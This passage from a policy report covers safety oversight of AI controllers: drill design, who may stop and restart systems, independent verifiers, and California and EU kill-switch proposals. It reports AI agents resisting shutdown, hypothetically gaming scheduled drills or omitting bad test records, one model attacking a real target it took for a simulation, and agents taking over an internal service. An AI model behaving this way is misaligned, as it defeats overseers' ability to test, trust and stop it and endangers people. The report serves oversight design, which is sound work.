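trials. At a million images a second, the count of 4.6 billion would take 77 minutes and the Hoeffding version about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could make a developer abandon a system that is safe enough.

Computing time is one obstacle to the smaller number. Another is that millions of random alterations to a few thousand photographs are not equivalent to billions of independent encounters with pedestrians.

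Fitting a normal curve reduces the number of alterations needed for each photograph, but the result then depends on the curve's tail. A probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the mean. A thousand samples would rarely include a value beyond about three, so they cannot show whether the curve is accurate at six. In one check on a language model, the method's estimate differed from the true value by 0.17 percentage points. That error is small for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion target.

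The certificate also doesn't count pedestrians whom the model misses in the original image, because it starts from photographs that the model already classifies correctly. It compares a failure probability per altered image with a target per operating hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if any single error could cause a failure, the limit for each image would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴. The paper excludes deliberate attacks and unfamiliar conditions, and it does not apply the method to a deployed braking system.

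Still, the proposal includes useful rules. The authority sets the acceptable failure rate before seeing the results, the developer repeats the test after every material update, and a runtime monitor switches to a fallback when conditions go beyond those tested. A company could apply these rules to a claim it can test, such as a failure rate below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Counting failures directly, this requires about 3,000 failure-free trials, while Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million.

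### What the controller may know about a test

Controlled studies have found AI agents interfering with attempts to shut them down, so testers should try the stop mechanism while the controller is active, has its usual permissions and has unfinished work.

The controller should not be able to tell a drill from a real demand. Otherwise, a good result might show only how it behaves during drills. This has happened with conventional software. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and use their full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

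An AI controller could learn a similar pattern without anyone intending it. Suppose every drill is at 10:00 on the first Monday of the month, and a failed drill lowers the controller's score in training. The controller may learn to cool the vessel shortly beforehand, so each drill starts from an unusually safe state. Testers can avoid this by choosing drill times at random, sending drill signals through the normal inputs, and keeping the schedule on a system the controller cannot read.

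Mistaking reality for a drill is also dangerous. In one of Anthropic's incidents described earlier, the model concluded that a real target was part of a simulation and attacked it. Developers should therefore not teach a controller that unusual situations are probably tests. The database gate is busy enough that they can compare how the agent behaves after blocked test commands with how it behaves after blocked real ones. The reactor has too few real excursions for this comparison.

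The controller should not be able to write, change or delete test records. A fault in its clock could make a slow valve appear fast, and a controller that gains from good results would have an incentive to omit bad ones. A separate recorder should take the valve position, flow and time directly from the instruments. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires the record to include the date, the equipment tested, who tested it and the results, such as the condition in which the testers found and left the equipment.

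The condition before the test matters because engineers use these records to estimate failure rates. If a technician frees a sticking valve before the test and then writes that it closed normally, the failure is missing from the data. Suppose the reactor's records omit half of all failures this way. The estimated failure rate falls from 0.01 to 0.005 a year, and the calculated PFD falls to 0.0025. The company could then test every two years, believing the PFD would still be 0.005, when it would be 0.01.

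## Who controls, checks and may use the paths

People can weaken a protective path without touching its equipment. If a production manager is allowed to raise a reactor's trip setpoint, they can make the vessel less safe with one change on a screen. The next proof test will still pass because technicians test the trip against the new value. The people around an AI controller therefore need limits on their authority, as the controller does.

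### Five powers over a path

Control over a protective path consists of five powers: to design it, change its settings, approve a bypass, order a stop and permit a restart. The table shows one way to divide these powers for the reactor and for the agent that pays a company's suppliers.

| Power | Reactor | Payment agent | Who should not decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the path | Safety engineers | Security team | Developers of the AI |
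| Change its settings | Safety engineer, if the change makes the trip less sensitive | Finance director, if the change raises a payment limit | Anyone whose pay depends on output |
| Approve a bypass | Safety engineer | Security lead | The team that wants the bypass |
| Order a stop | Anyone on site | Any employee who sees a wrong payment | No restriction |
| Permit a restart | Shift manager and safety engineer together | Finance director and security lead together | The team that runs the AI |

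The AI controller should hold only one of these powers, the power to trip the plant. Engineers should count how often it trips the plant, since a controller could learn to use trips as routine cooling.

Someone who holds two of the powers can sometimes remove the protection without breaking any rule. Suppose the reactor trips three times in a week, and the production manager may both change the setpoint and permit a restart. Raising the setpoint from 225 to 232 °C would reduce the trips and get the plant running again the same afternoon. But the vessel can heat another 10 °C after a trip starts, so the fastest runaway would reach 242 °C and destroy the vessel, even with a perfectly accurate sensor. A manager who could approve both bypasses and restarts could start the plant with no trip at all, when excursions are more likely than usual.

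Designers who assess their own work can miss mistakes even when they want to find every one, because they check the design with the same misunderstanding that led to the mistakes.

The power to stop should be easy to use. Suppose five people are on shift, and each has a 0.7 probability of recognising a particular danger, independently of the others. If any one of them may stop the plant, the chance that nobody does is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. If two must agree, that chance rises to about 3 per cent.

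A restart needs the opposite rule, under which both reviewers must approve. Suppose a fault remains after a trip and each of two reviewers has a 20 per cent chance of overlooking it. The plant then restarts with the fault 36 per cent of the time if either reviewer may approve the restart, but only 4 per cent of the time if both must. This again assumes that the two judge independently, and reviewers who read the same summary of the incident may well miss the same fault.

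Separating the power to stop the system from the power to restart it can make operators hesitate to press the button on a vague suspicion, for example when a restart takes two signatures and half a day. It helps to give them a milder option that they can reverse more easily, such as switching to the conventional controller. The company should also make clear that nobody will be penalised for a false stop made in good faith.

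*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a similar division for AI systems in general, in which a monitor under independent governance checks consequential actions and an accountable person must authorise recovery after a stop. The paper is conceptual and reports no implementation or measurements, so it supports the reasoning behind the division but provides no evidence of any particular gain in safety.

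### How independent the assessor must be

An **independent verifier** is a person or organisation that checks a safeguard and does not answer to those who build or run the controller. IEC 61508 calls its main check a functional safety assessment and sets a minimum level of independence for the assessor. For the hazard analysis, installation and operation, the minimum depends on how bad an accident could be. For the design of the protective equipment, it depends on the safety integrity level.

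| Minimum independence | Worst consequence | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Minor injury | SIL 1 |
| Independent person or department | Serious permanent injury, or one death | SIL 2 |
| Independent department or organisation | Several deaths | SIL 3 |
| Independent organisation | Very many deaths | SIL 4 |

Where the standard allows two levels of independence for the assessor, the choice depends on experience, complexity and novelty. A company that has built many similar systems can more easily justify the less independent assessor, but one using a new design or technology should choose the more independent one.

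The reactor's trip is in the SIL 2 band and uses familiar parts, so an independent person might be enough to assess its design. But if a burst vessel could kill several people, the hazard analysis needs at least an independent department to assess it. The AI controller is new technology that could cause excursions nobody has seen before, which is a good reason to have an independent organisation assess it.

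The standard requires an "independent organisation" to have separate management and resources, and a large company may be able to meet this requirement with an internal group. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 is less strict, requiring only that the assessment team include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team.

Both standards focus on whether the assessor took part in the work and who manages the assessor. They contain much less on who chose the assessor, who pays, and who can end the contract, which are the main questions in the current argument about AI.

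### When developers check themselves

AI developers know their systems better than anyone else, and they can test a new version hours after training it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes a division of work based on this advantage. Companies design and carry out their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. The report argues that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to prescribe the right practices now, but that waiting for better evidence could leave society exposed. Co-author Tino Cuéllar is Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to the news organisation CalMatters, so the report comes partly from inside the industry.

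Aviation shows what can go wrong if the verification is weak. The US Federal Aviation Administration has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, partly because it doesn't have enough specialists. The House committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX accidents found inherent conflicts of interest in this arrangement. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents in this role had perceived potential "undue pressure". Defenders of delegation can answer that commercial flying became extremely safe under the same system. Both points can be true if delegation works only while the regulator can still question what the manufacturer's employees report.

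The failures at OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier don't suggest that staff were hiding known dangers. An outsider with the same information might also have let OpenAI's evaluation continue and then restart. But an outsider would not have needed its results, and could have insisted on an explanation of the agents' behaviour before the restart.

A sensible compromise is to let developers run most of the tests while the verifier chooses some of the cases, reads the original records and decides whether the result supports the claim. If the verifier sees only the developer's summary, the check adds little.

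### California's laws and executive order

California, home to several of the largest AI companies, has passed more AI bills than any other US state. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and keep the ability to shut a model down promptly.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes California's 2025 law, Senate Bill 53, as a compromise that requires transparency. Large developers must publish frameworks that explain how they assess catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. An earlier version of the bill would also have required independent audits from 2030, but its supporters dropped that requirement to answer opponents' concerns, according to a legislative analysis by the California Assembly.

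As a result, the law holds companies to their own published commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check them, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that begin to fill this gap. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety risks. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the state must certify such organisations by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

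Newsom then tried to speed up both laws. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the application criteria for verifiers, and until 1 December 2027 to carry out its first duties under the auditor law. The order also told the agency to report by 16 November on whether the state could usefully require:

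- verifiers inside the laboratories of all large developers, to carry out periodic audits and evaluations
- independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file
- a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with a verifier checking continually that it works
- reports of a wider range of incidents in which developers lose control of a model.

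CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order did not itself require any company to install a kill switch.

### The report of 16 November

The agency published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on the day of the deadline. It had consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* set out its main proposals:

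- **Shutdown capability:** Developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency.
- **Licensed verifiers:** The state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical expertise. Verifiers would turn state standards into tests, have enough access to the models to carry them out, and give regulators their findings without redactions.
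- **Assignment by the state:** The state should consider assigning evaluations to verifiers itself, so that companies no longer hire their own.
- **Incident reports:** Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days.
- **Emergency orders:** State officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control.

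An emergency order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it temporarily. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance.

The report also recommends wider protection for whistleblowers, including contractors and former employees. This would give people inside a company an escalation path that doesn't depend on their managers. A separate proposal would let the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

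These are all recommendations, and California has no such emergency power today. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators cannot introduce new bills until they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" from January, so the proposals may survive even if the legislature misses Newsom's deadline.

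### Testing the proposals against an incident

The OpenAI incident shows how much the reporting deadline could matter. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. A 48-hour limit would have required a report by 7 July, the day the evaluations resumed and four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A 15-day limit would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

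But neither deadline applies if the law doesn't count the discovery as an incident. According to CalMatters, SB 53 covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", so the takeover of an internal service would probably not qualify. Widening the definition is therefore at least as important as shortening the deadline. Even a prompt report would not have stopped the evaluations from resuming unless somebody at the state had read it within hours and had the authority to act on it.

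The rule for ending an emergency order looks weaker than the reactor's restart rule. After a trip, the temperature soon falls and the immediate danger passes, but the plant stays shut until two people have found the cause. According to UA.News, the state would have to lift its order once the imminent danger had passed, and would investigate afterwards. A developer could then restart an AI system that still has the fault. Legislators could avoid this by letting the model return in stages, first without its tools and later with its full permissions, as the investigation rules out possible causes.

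The investigation could also involve a conflict of interest. If the Office of Emergency Services both issued and investigated the orders, it would be judging its own decisions. The office that investigates an order should not be the one that issued it.

The trigger for emergency orders is another weakness. Bureau of AI's blog post *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that both the California and the federal proposals assume that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe and act on it. A court can review whether there was "compelling evidence", but that standard doesn't help an official decide quickly whether to act. The law could add measurable conditions for narrower orders. For example, the state could order a developer to disconnect an evaluation if a model has reached outside systems without permission and the developer cannot show within an hour that the access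 has ended.

### The European Union, Congress and Britain

The European Union's AI Act gives the people who oversee a high-risk AI system the power to stop it. Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to halt it in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The Act requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

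Article 14 does not specify who may permit a restart, and it does not require the overseer to be independent of production. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider may assess its own compliance. The reactor's AI controller might not be covered, because the Act's list of high-risk infrastructure includes road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production.

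The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of most of these duties. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The AI Kill Switch Act, one of several US federal proposals, would give the power to the federal government. The bill's requirement to preserve the model's weights would also make a wrongful order easier to reverse, since a company that had deleted the weights could not restore the service. According to Bureau of AI, neither the California proposals nor the federal ones it examined had become law by 23 November.

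The British government rejected a kill-switch power because people could still build or misuse a blocked model elsewhere. That is a good objection to a national ban on a model that anyone can download. It is much weaker against an order to stop an agent that a British company runs on its own equipment, because the company, its bank and its network provider are all subject to British law. For now, Britain leaves the power to stop such agents with their operators, since the National Cyber Security Centre's guidance on halting agents is only advice.

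The EU and California approaches solve different problems. An overseer with a stop button can act within seconds on one system but has no authority over the same model elsewhere. A state can reach every customer of a developer within its jurisdiction, but it will need hours to gather evidence and decide. The reactor would need an overseer with a stop button even if a state could also order a shutdown.

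### Who chooses and pays the verifier

AI evaluators usually audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so they can keep working with them.

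The Next Web reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face incident using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so depending on a company doesn't always stop an auditor from criticizing it. But OpenAI could have refused to provide the credits, and a less determined auditor might have asked fewer questions to keep them.

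Outside assessors also depend on the company for access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said it would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list.

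OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it is giving them deep access to the tools and models most important for checking its safety claims. Some limits are reasonable, since an assessor with access to everything would be a security risk. But an employee may not want to raise a concern if OpenAI must first know about the conversation. A better rule would let assessors speak to any employee in confidence and require OpenAI's consent only before they publish trade secrets.

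A company's right to choose its auditor can weaken the check even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five verifiers have a 2, 5, 10, 15 and 30 per cent chance of passing an unsafe model. If the state assigns one at random, the average chance is 12.4 per cent. If the developer picks the least demanding, it is 30 per cent. And if the developer may keep trying until one verifier passes the model, the chance is

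1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.50,

assuming that the verifiers make unrelated mistakes.

A field experiment in another industry supports assignment by the state. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. The researchers randomly selected a group of factories whose auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and independent teams repeated some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their emissions.

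The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from assignment alone. Measuring smoke is far simpler than judging whether an AI model is safe, because a second team can repeat the measurement and show that the first was wrong. Still, the experiment suggests that California should combine assignment with repeat checks by a second verifier.

The legislature has not yet decided these points. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supporters' reactions, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI notes that the November report leaves open who selects and pays verifiers. The report's proposal for a surcharge on the fees that companies pay to auditors suggests that companies would still pay. That need not be a serious problem if the state chooses the verifier, sets the fee and collects the money before the work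 begins, because the company then cannot reward a favourable result.

### Whether enough experts exist

Critics of mandatory verification doubt that anyone outside the companies can do it. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, writes that AI oversight may be impossible and too expensive, and that laws like SB 813 become outdated almost immediately.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at about five. If each released four major models a year, and a team of five needed six weeks to check each model, the checks would take 600 person-weeks a year, or about 13 full-time specialists. Twenty investigations a year, each using $400,000 of computing, would cost $8 million. Neither of these rough figures is prohibitive for the state or for companies of this size. Permanent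 teams inside every laboratory might need several times as many people, whom the developers also compete to hire.

The scarcity of experts may even favour a public body. The Institute suggests that, with so few developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private verifiers. A single team would also see problems that recur across companies. However, its blind spots would affect every assessment, whereas several verifiers using different methods might catch each other's omissions.

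Too few staff can weaken a legal requirement. The Institute describes a federal proposal under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing centre, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. With 20 models a year and capacity to evaluate 15, a quarter would be released without a completed evaluation. In the reactor's action rules, a missed deadline always leads to more protection. Under the same principle, a model would get only a limited release until its evaluation was complete, which would give developers a strong interest in a well-staffed centre.

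The objection that laws become outdated is fair when a law specifies tests. The approach in California's report avoids some of this problem by having the state set standards and verifiers turn them into test procedures, which they could revise without a new law. But this also gives verifiers considerable power. A vague standard lets a lenient verifier write an easy test, so the state would have to check the tests as well as the results.

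### Abuse of power and wrongful shutdowns

A government that can switch off an AI model might use that power against a company it dislikes, or to block information before an election. Even a well-intentioned order can do more harm than officials expect. For example, the export-control order described earlier targeted only foreign nationals but cut off every user of two Claude models.

The safeguards in California's report are court review, a rule that orders must use the least restrictive measure, and a duty to lift an order when the danger has passed. Court review comes after the order takes effect, so it cannot prevent the first hours or days of harm from a wrongful shutdown. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand would protect developers better, but there may be no time for a hearing in an emergency; the attack on Hugging Face, for example, was over within three days.

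The cost of a mistake depends greatly on how broad the order is. Suppose that withdrawing a model for a day costs its users $1 billion, and that the catastrophe would cost $50 billion. By the rule used earlier for trigger thresholds, the shutdown is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe exceeds

1 / (1 + 50) ≈ 2 per cent.

A narrower order that suspends only the suspicious accounts might cost $10 million. If it worked equally well, it would be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.02 per cent, a hundredth of the threshold for a full shutdown. The least-restrictive-measure rule therefore protects developers and lets the state act much earlier.

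"Compelling evidence" suggests a probability far above 2 per cent. On the costs alone, that standard would make the state wait too long. But if officials ordered a full shutdown at 2 per cent, about 49 in 50 of those orders would be unnecessary, and companies and the public would soon stop accepting them. A demanding standard also limits the damage when officials' estimates are wrong or self-serving. A law could reasonably require compelling evidence for withdrawing a model from everyone and a lower standard for an order that affects a few accounts or one evaluation.

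Additional checks could make abuse harder without much delay. Rules could require two officials from separate offices to sign any broad order and give written reasons, and require the court to hold a hearing within 72 hours. If the court missed that deadline, the order could shrink by default to the measure that a licensed verifier considers sufficient, until the court decides. This would avoid both restoring the model automatically, which might bring back a real danger, and leaving it off indefinitely, which would let the state win by delay.
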